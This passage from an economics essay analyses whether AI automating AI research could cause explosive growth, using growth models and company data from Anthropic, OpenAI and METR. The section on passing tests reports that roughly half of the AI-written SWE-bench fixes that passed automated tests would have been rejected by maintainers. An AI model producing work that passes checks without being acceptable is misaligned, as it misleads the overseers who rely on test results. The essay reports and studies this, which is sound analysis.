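Aghion and colleagues assumed that machines take over the same proportion of the remaining tasks every year, which leads to steady growth. Later models add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve the machines, the machines take over more research tasks, and research then produces more ideas. When φ is below 1, ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against this loop.

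If machines are abundant, the formula by Aghion and colleagues shows which force wins. Each 1% fall in the human share raises effective research input by 1/(1−σ) per cent. Each 1% rise in knowledge means that research needs (1−φ) per cent more input to keep growing at the same rate. Growth in knowledge therefore speeds up if:

percentage fall in the human share for each 1% of new knowledge > (1−σ) × (1−φ)

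With σ at 0.3 and φ at −2, the threshold is 2.1, so each doubling of knowledge would have to automate more than three quarters of the tasks people still do. If φ were 0.5, automating about a fifth would be enough.

### Jones and Tonetti's model

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti model this feedback in the whole American economy. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. Research adds to a single stock of ideas, which makes people more productive and machines much more so. Firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply than workers. Output then rises, so research spending rises too, and the cycle repeats.

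The model ranks tasks by how well machines do them compared with people. Jones and Tonetti chose the shape of this ranking to best fit the data from 1950 to 2023. Over that period, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% to 81%, while capital's share of income rose from 35% to 42%.

Switching a task to machines brings no immediate gain, because firms switch exactly when the two options cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. In the slower of the two calibrations, machines initially improve by about 4% a year and people by 0.5%. At those rates, after 20 years a machine would be more than twice as productive at the task, while a person would be only 10% more productive. This describes gradual mechanisation well but fits AI less well, because an AI system that first masters a task at a tenth of the human cost brings a large gain at once.

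In this model, research draws on the output of the whole economy rather than on its own set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on calming patients with dementia, rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergartens for at least several decades. The model has these tasks slow research as much as they slow everything else, even though they aren't steps in a research project. It therefore understates how fast research will go if AI automates research sooner than the rest of the economy, and overstates it if research turns out to be harder to automate than most work.

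### Slow and fast calibrations

Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI is a continuation of past automation. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Both runs use a σ of 0.3 and a φ of −2.

| | AI continues past patterns | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Data matched | All private business | Computer industry |
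| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial yearly fall in the human share of tasks | 1.7% | 4% |
| Initial growth in income per person | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |

In the first case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second case, it becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

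Part of the small acceleration in the first case may not come from automation. The historical data imply that productivity from other sources, such as how well the economy allocates its resources, has been falling by 0.6% a year. Jones and Tonetti assume that this decline gradually stops. That alone would eventually add 0.6 percentage points to growth, more than the whole rise from 2.0% to 2.5%, although the decline may not have stopped completely by 2075.

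### Why the acceleration takes so long

Whether growth explodes depends on a measure of the total feedback, which the paper writes as a capital Φ. To avoid confusion with φ, it appears here as F:

F = [λ/(1−φ)] × [θₚ + θₘ × s/(1−s)]

The first bracket describes research. λ is the percentage rise in new ideas from 1% more research spending, which the paper sets at 1. The second bracket describes how ideas affect productivity. θₚ and θₘ are the percentage rises in the productivity of people and machines from 1% more ideas. Capital's long-run share of income is s. The term s/(1−s) accounts for a second loop, in which better machines raise output and the extra output pays for more machines.

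If the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it, growth explodes when F is above 1. When F is below 1, growth in income per person settles at F × n/(1−F), where n is population growth. F is 0.95 when calibrated to private business and 2.06 when calibrated to the computer industry. With n at 1%, the private business calibration implies eventual growth of 19% a year, but the economy takes centuries to get near that rate.

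An F of 0.95 is close enough to 1 that small errors matter. If machines had outpaced people by 3.9 points a year instead of 3.6, F would have been slightly above 1. (The paper lists one parameter as 3.46, which would put s at 41% and F at 1.13. Its stated results match 3.93, the value listed for a neighbouring parameter, so the two were probably swapped.) Jones and Tonetti found an F above 1 in the January version, which used a larger gap between machines and people.

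Over the next few decades, however, whether F is above or below 1 makes little difference. The January version put the gain in income by 2060 at 19%, compared with 13% in the March version. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until an explosion, 1/((F−1) × the starting growth rate). With growth starting at 2%, an F of 1.05 gives 1,000 years. For the computer industry, the formula gives 23 years, but the full simulation gives about 40 because tasks still done by people slow the early stages.

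F also depends on σ, through a version of the formula that uses observable growth rates:

F ≈ (people's productivity growth + x/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

Here x is the yearly percentage fall in the human share of tasks. If people improve by 0.5%, x is 1.7% and total output grows by 3%, then F is 0.7 at σ = 0, about 1 at σ = 0.3 and 1.3 at σ = 0.5. A fall in the human share raises output more when tasks substitute for each other more easily.

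### If 3% of tasks always need people

Jones and Tonetti also ran both calibrations with 3% of tasks that machines can never do, which reversed the long-run result. Labour's share of income rises towards 100%, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they keep. They set this rate by introspection at 0.5% a year, so growth would end up slower than it is today.

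In the slower calibration, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks, all but 3%, or a share that approaches 100% without reaching it. People did 19% of tasks in 2023. If that share shrank by a steady 1.7% a year, it would take over a century to fall to 3%.

We can't tell from past growth whether some tasks will always need people, and Jones and Tonetti don't claim that we can. For someone planning research over the next 20 years, the speed of automation matters much more than whether it will ever be complete. But the faster automation proceeds, the sooner a task that always needs people would become important. In the calibration based on computers, whether such a task exists determines whether growth explodes or slows by about 2060.

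### Several fields that speed each other up

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, separate research into sectors whose advances help each other. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips help researchers improve software. Higher output also pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues give the resulting condition for accelerating growth as:

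ρ(M) > 1

M is a grid of numbers with a row and a column for each stock that accumulates, such as software knowledge or chips. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly addition to one stock rises when that stock or another rises by 1%. ρ(M) is the grid's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops.

Suppose there are only two fields, and 1% more knowledge in either raises new discoveries by 0.5% in the same field and 0.6% in the other. Neither field could accelerate alone, because its discoveries would rise by a smaller percentage than its knowledge. But if knowledge grows by 1% in both, discoveries in each rise by 1.1%, so the fields accelerate together, an effect that is missed when each field is modeled separately.

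In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Because the simulation leaves no software research tasks to people, it doesn't show whether tasks still done by people would prevent a singularity. Davidson and colleagues address bottlenecks in a separate result, finding that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

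### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's model gives a definite meaning to "fast enough" for AI research. It holds the number of researchers and chips fixed and asks whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating. Tadepalli finds that this requires two conditions:

efficiency: λη/(1−φ) > 1

capability: λμ/((1−σ)(1−φ)) > 1

In these formulas, φ describes how existing AI technology affects further progress (Tadepalli writes 1−φ as β), and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. When AI technology improves by 1%, the work AI gets from each chip rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. If λ is 1, the capability condition is the same as the threshold for knowledge growth at the start of this section.

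Both conditions must hold. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks people still do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves fast enough, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Progress can explode in this model even though the human-only share never reaches zero, because each advance in AI also speeds up the next round of automation.

Tadepalli used METR's "time horizon" to estimate how fast that share is shrinking. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 software and research tasks, he estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. He attributed 46% of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power, which his model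 holds constant.

The left side of the capability condition comes to 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), while that of the efficiency condition is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws, which he cautions is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws, so human-held tasks were usually not what prevented an explosion.

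This result depends much less on σ than the estimates of a fixed ceiling do. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, but even at σ = 0 the central estimate for capability would be about 1.35, still above 1. Knowing the true σ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion happens, compared with 45% for knowing the rate of efficiency progress.

The model's weak point is its assumption that length determines how hard a task is for AI. In this model, a system with a ten-hour time horizon can do every task that takes a person less than ten hours. But a safety officer might take five minutes to approve an experiment, and a researcher can choose the wrong question in moments. If even a small fixed set of essential tasks stays with people regardless of length, the capability condition eventually fails. The model also leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new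 AI models, so it can't show whether either would be a bottleneck.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily mean a sudden explosion either. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5% in the long run. The estimate also relies on past growth rates, which is the conventional method according to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. It could therefore miss Trammell's limit on how much work a very large AI workforce can do in parallel.

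### Measuring the loop directly

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues avoid specifying how people, AI systems and chips combine. In their basic model, progress accelerates if:

φ + a × b > 1

Here φ is the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic improvement when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient, with everything else unchanged. The other two terms describe the feedback loop through AI. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise AI capabilities by *b*%, and each 1% rise in capabilities speeds up the search for better algorithms by *a*%.

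If AI can do only some research tasks and humans must do the rest, making AI better at its tasks helps less and less, so a falls. An acceleration can then start and later stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose an AI system spends half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI can improve only the first. Making the first process nine times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient. Another 1% improvement in the first process then adds only about 0.1% overall, compared with 0.5% at the start. Rapid progress in one part of AI research is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

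They also made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. That figure has been rising, so they don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon. But people often misjudge how much AI helps them, and the estimate doesn't include a direct measurement of the tasks humans still do.

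The acceleration might also be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. An AI system could become extremely good at optimising code, which can be tested quickly, without getting much better at work where good data are scarce. AI research would then speed up while drug development, for instance, stayed close to its old pace.

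### Whether past automation is a good guide

Coey mainly objects that Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model on more than 40 years of data, although the past three to five years may have changed the relationships it relies on. Coey suggests that AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and raise λ by helping them choose better experiments. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it can't represent AI research that speeds itself up. Coey would add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI, as a third way of doing each task.

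A higher φ would make a large difference. In the slower calibration, with everything else unchanged, raising φ from −2 to −1 would increase F to 1.4, and the rough formula would give an explosion after 117 years. Raising φ to 0 would increase F to 2.9 and shorten the wait to 27 years. These dates are probably too early, as the formula's date for the computer industry was. Coey's evidence that AI is changing φ is what he calls accumulating anecdotes. There is less room to raise λ, which is already 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

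The blogger who predicts general-purpose robots by around 2030 accepts most of the model but not its speed of automation. The historical data end in 2023 at the latest, so they would barely show the effects of AI systems that can learn many kinds of task. The blogger also expects the rapid growth in METR's time horizon to extend to physical work. That is a large extrapolation, since METR measures the time horizon on computer tasks.

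Jones and Tonetti start from history because they see AI as the latest form of an automation process that has lasted at least a century. They call their simulations inherently speculative, but past automation at least constrains the numbers, whereas many papers on explosive growth show only that it is possible in theory. The March version of their paper, which appeared after Coey's essay, also includes the much faster case based on computers. Jones and Tonetti consider the two cases extremes and expect the truth to be a mixture. In his own paper, Charles Jones adds that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains arrive late. Coey quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model" and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

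Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how fast the human share of tasks is falling. Tadepalli gives one estimate, Jones and Tonetti give another, and Anthropic's figures allow a third. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work by itself in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only at a high level. The last column shows how long the human share would take to fall from 20% to 1% if each rate stayed constant.

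| Estimate | Yearly fall in the human share | Time to fall from 20% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 1.7% | 176 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 4% | 75 years |
| Anthropic's research, March to August 2026 | about 50% | about 4 years |
| Tadepalli, from better software alone | about 69% | about 2.6 years |

These estimates could all be right, because they measure different things. The top two rows cover physical as well as office work, while the bottom two cover mostly digital work related to AI. The Anthropic figure also covers only one company over five months, and humans still do the supervision. Still, even in the case that Jones and Tonetti call an extreme, automation is far slower than it has recently been in AI research, so their results are a better guide to the whole economy than to the speed of AI research.

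### Whether machines can take over every essential task

In a 2025 paper, the economist Pascual Restrepo argued that machines will eventually do all the work that limits growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) sets out the argument. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any human task with a finite amount of computing power. As the rest of the economy grows, an essential task that falls behind becomes ever more valuable. Eventually it is worth automating, however much computing power that takes. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero.

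Bara's reply uses Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, are often hard for machines, while logic and mathematics take relatively little computing power. He assumes an hour of physical work requires ten million times as much computing power as an hour of mental work. In his example, the world's computing power grows by 22% a year, and AI takes over the mental work after 11.5 years but the physical work only after 92.

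Those dates aren't forecasts. The example covers the work of only about 500,000 people, and it appears to use an estimate of the world's computing power per second as the total for a year. Correcting that alone would put the automation of physical work about six years away. Bara's more general conclusion doesn't depend on the dates. If automating physical work takes a finite amount of computing power, and computing power keeps growing, Restrepo is eventually right. People keep essential physical tasks permanently only if no amount of computing power would let machines do them, or if computing power stops growing.

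Even then, work that always requires people doesn't necessarily cap output. Bara's result for wages assumes σ = 1, in which case people keep a constant share of income while output grows without limit. In his example, which gives mental and physical work equal weight, output would grow about half as fast as computing power.

In research, tasks that rules reserve for people may be a better example than robotics of work that computing power can't take over. More computing power doesn't let an AI system sign a form that the law requires a person to sign. But Bara's argument depends on such tasks being permanent, and legislators can change the law. Restrepo's argument suggests that the pressure to change it would grow as the rest of research sped up.

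The September 2026 paper that reports Anthropic's figures has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks as one of four obstacles to an explosion in AI progress. The others are diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, and slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more. They conclude that hard-to-automate tasks "need not prevent" an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

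Chan and colleagues describe the evidence for this as indirect. It consists of the model by Davidson and colleagues, which isn't independent support because Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek worked on both papers. In that model, automation has to advance quickly in both hardware and software research, and new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues also say that nobody has the data to show which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they will hold back progress. They propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report this information, much of which exists only inside the companies.

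## Checking estimates against the observed pace of research

If research is limited by a few tasks that people still do, records of the work should show the output of automated tasks rising much faster than the number of finished results. Work should also pile up in front of the human tasks, and staff time and money should shift towards them. If the number of finished results instead grew about as fast as the output of automated tasks, that would be strong evidence against a bottleneck.

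However, a gap between tasks and results doesn't prove there is a ceiling. Suppose a company's engineers produce eight times as much code and nothing else changes. If coding was originally a third of research costs, research output doubles at σ = 1, where no ceiling exists. Output also doubles at σ = 0.5 if coding was 57% of costs, and at σ = 0.3 if it was 81%. Inferring σ from the gap therefore requires knowing coding's original share of costs.

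Results also arrive late. METR (2026), the evaluator behind the time-horizon measure, notes that an advance shows up in tests of AI capability only once a trained model contains it. Analysts must then separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and extra computing power. Despite these problems, AI research has the best data of any field, because AI companies record nearly everything their staff and agents do.

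### What the companies report about their work

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic puts the share at more than 80% for May 2026. It considers that figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining code includes files that no person wrote either. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose eightfold by the second quarter of 2026.

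Lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, and some of the extra code does jobs nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company had long been willing to do without them. Even so, Thomas Kwa argues in a short research update in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents more than double an individual researcher's productivity.

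Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their answers and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

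The share of work AI completes with only high-level supervision rose fastest, from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues take these figures from a September paper by Marina Favaro and P. Wright of Anthropic. If the tasks AI took over used to fill 26% of people's time and now took none, people could do 1.35 times as much as before. The gain would be smaller if the 26% included jobs like the 800 fixes, and larger if AI also sped up the work people still direct closely.

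OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures running time, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end counts as much as one that solves a problem. OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company had much more computing power by then than when it began tracking this in January 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind all these measures, and the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort.

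The evidence on queues is mixed. Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, while fewer researchers at OpenAI now ask other teams for technical help.

Spending has so far moved towards AI. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. This doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because AI's share of spending can rise for as long as it keeps taking over new tasks. But these figures don't show the shift in spending towards human work that Baumol's argument predicts.

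### Passing the tests and finishing the work

An AI system's success rate on benchmark tasks can overstate how much finished work it produces. In March 2026, METR studied AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI system receives a real bug report and must write a fix that passes the project's automated tests. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

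An agent that passed 80% of tasks would therefore produce acceptable work on only about 40%, and a maintainer would need to read, on average, two passing fixes to find one worth merging. METR adds that human feedback or better prompting might make the agents more useful than this suggests. The agents tested were also older than those the companies use now.

The finding is no reason to halve Anthropic's eightfold increase, because Anthropic counts code only after merging it. It matters more for benchmark scores and for success rates that a classifier assigns. If maintainers rejected a constant share of passing work, these measures would exaggerate how much agents can do but not how fast they improve. For example, if the pass rate rose from 20% to 80% and maintainers always rejected half of the passing work, the share of acceptable work would still quadruple, from 10% to 40%. The trend would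 mislead only if the rejection rate changed, for example because agents had taken on larger jobs that tests cover less well.

### How fast Anthropic's models improve

The best outside estimate of results comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with extensive access to internal data, but the company redacted more than half of the evidence they found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public part. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its staff.

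The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in August that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than twofold. METR read the private version of the same report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

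Progress roughly doubled while code per engineer rose eightfold. A bottleneck would produce such a gap, but some bottleneck estimates imply less than a doubling of progress. Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would require AI to raise productivity about ten times as much as the company had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research takes this to mean about a 40-fold gain in the speed of labour and guesses that fivefold would be enough. If progress depends on labour through a constant exponent, a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 on Redwood's. METR's figure is closer to Redwood's, unless the staff underestimated their own gains, which would be unusual.

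Tom Davidson, who worked on the model of linked research sectors, goes further in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold, but adds that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

We can use the ceiling formulas to test this argument, because a ceiling must be at least as high as any speed-up that has already happened. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. The table shows the smallest share of tasks, measured by cost, that AI must have taken over for various speed-ups to be possible.

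| Speed-up due to AI | σ = 0.3, no reallocation | σ = 0.3, with reallocation | σ = 0.5, no reallocation | σ = 0.5, with reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 46% | 17% | 23% | 12% |
| 1.7 | 71% | 31% | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 92% | 54% | 67% | 42% |

If people account for about a third of research costs, as the salary estimate collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, a factor of 1.7 would require AI to have taken over nearly all human work at σ = 0.3 and about 70% of it at σ = 0.5, even with full reallocation. Both shares are hard to reconcile with a company where AI finished 26% of the work largely on its own.

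Something in this calculation must be wrong. σ could be higher than 0.5, people's share of costs could be larger than a third, or AI could have caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses. AI may also help researchers get more out of the same computing power, which would speed up tasks outside the salary bill. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The company cautions that this isn't a real-world training speed-up, but even a small fraction of it would ease a shortage of chips.

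In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have sped up each company's progress once, Anthropic's later than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the OpenAI part of this explanation, since it finds that the best score of any company began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Coding agents were too weak at that time to explain the change.

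The two explanations lead to different predictions. If AI caused the speedup, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its agents improve, and OpenAI should speed up a second time. If a training technique caused it, Anthropic's pace should now level off at about twice its old rate. A year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that speeds up far more. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better prediction.

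OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

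A better base model is much closer to a finished result than a line of code is, because producing one takes a good idea, working software, sound experiments, suitable data and a successful training run. If AI agents had caused the whole sevenfold increase, then without reallocation they would have had to take over at least 86% of the relevant costs at σ = 0.5, and at least 99% at σ = 0.3. Shares that high would be hard to reconcile with a tight bottleneck in judgment or review.

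More computing power could explain much of the change instead. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in computing power lowered the loss by 0.1. To sustain a decline of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would have to multiply its computing power by 36 every year. But a company that had built up 20 times the capacity of its last big training run could use it all at once and lower the loss by 0.13, about ten months' worth of progress at the new rate.

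The LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks something like this happened at OpenAI, according to *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used the computing power it had accumulated. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

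Anthropic's record makes a backlog more plausible. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test data, so the curves aren't directly comparable.

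If OpenAI's loss kept falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, a two-year backlog of research would no longer explain the decline, because the backlog would have run out. Averaged over the four years to late 2026, the decline is about 0.05 a year, a little over twice the earlier rate, which would be a much less surprising acceleration.

Better data are another possible cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer methods. The experiments were small, ended before OpenAI's acceleration, and measured benchmark scores instead of loss, but they show that a company could improve its models a great deal by collecting or filtering text, without better ideas about how to build them. On OpenAI's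 measure, adding training data that resemble the company's own code would lower the loss more than it improved the model in general.

There is also evidence that more computing power explains only part of the acceleration in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who believes that a very large part of the acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Research produces these efficiency gains, but this doesn't establish how much of that research AI did.

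Two broader measures of capability, the Epoch index and METR's own index, don't show a speedup in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which raises benchmark scores without affecting the loss. Kaplan similarly notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.

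The two kinds of measure have therefore sped up at different times. In 2024 the capability index accelerated while OpenAI's loss fell slowly, and in 2026 the loss fell faster while the index kept to its trend. One interpretation is that pretraining is only one task in building a capable model, and that later stages now limit how much better pretraining improves the result. The index may also be missing progress. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

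### Measurements that would settle more

Data on spending by task would help most, because every ceiling calculation depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on people, data, experiments and running AI systems for research. Even those four figures would replace the guess that people account for a third of costs. A company could also divide its spending on people between choosing projects, directing agents, reviewing work and everything else. If review's share of the budget rose while spending on review per finished project stayed constant, review would be a plausible bottleneck.

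Queue records are easier to collect. If the queue is stable, the average wait equals the number of items waiting divided by the number cleared each day. If 400 code changes are waiting and reviewers clear 100 a day, the average wait is four days. A company should also record how many items people abandon and how long reviewers spend on each one, because the queue's length alone doesn't show why it shrank. Reviewers may have become faster or stopped reading carefully, or researchers may have given up submitting work.

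Experiments that vary one input can separate AI's effect from everything else that changed in the same year. Suppose a company doubled the use of AI agents in some randomly chosen teams, which raised finished results by 5%, and doubled the hours of human review in others, which raised them by 40%. A 1% increase in agent use would then raise results by about 0.07%, and a 1% increase in review by about 0.49%. In the standard model, these effects should match the inputs' shares of cost if the company divides its budget well, so about 7% would go to agents and 49% to review. If review took only 10%, the company would either be spending too little on it or be unable to find more reviewers.

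The last measurement is finished results per researcher, adjusted for computing power. A company that improves its models twice as fast after doubling its staff and tripling its chips hasn't shown that AI sped up its research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording the share of technical advances that AI produced and the growth of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing power is needed to reach the same capability. To measure that growth, the company would have to retrain models with old and new methods on the same amount of computing power, which takes chips away from other research.

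Companies have a commercial reason to keep these numbers private. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could help other developers move faster, and OpenAI acknowledged that its loss record helps competitors judge where it stands. An outside auditor could check most of the measurements without publishing them, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor's conclusions.
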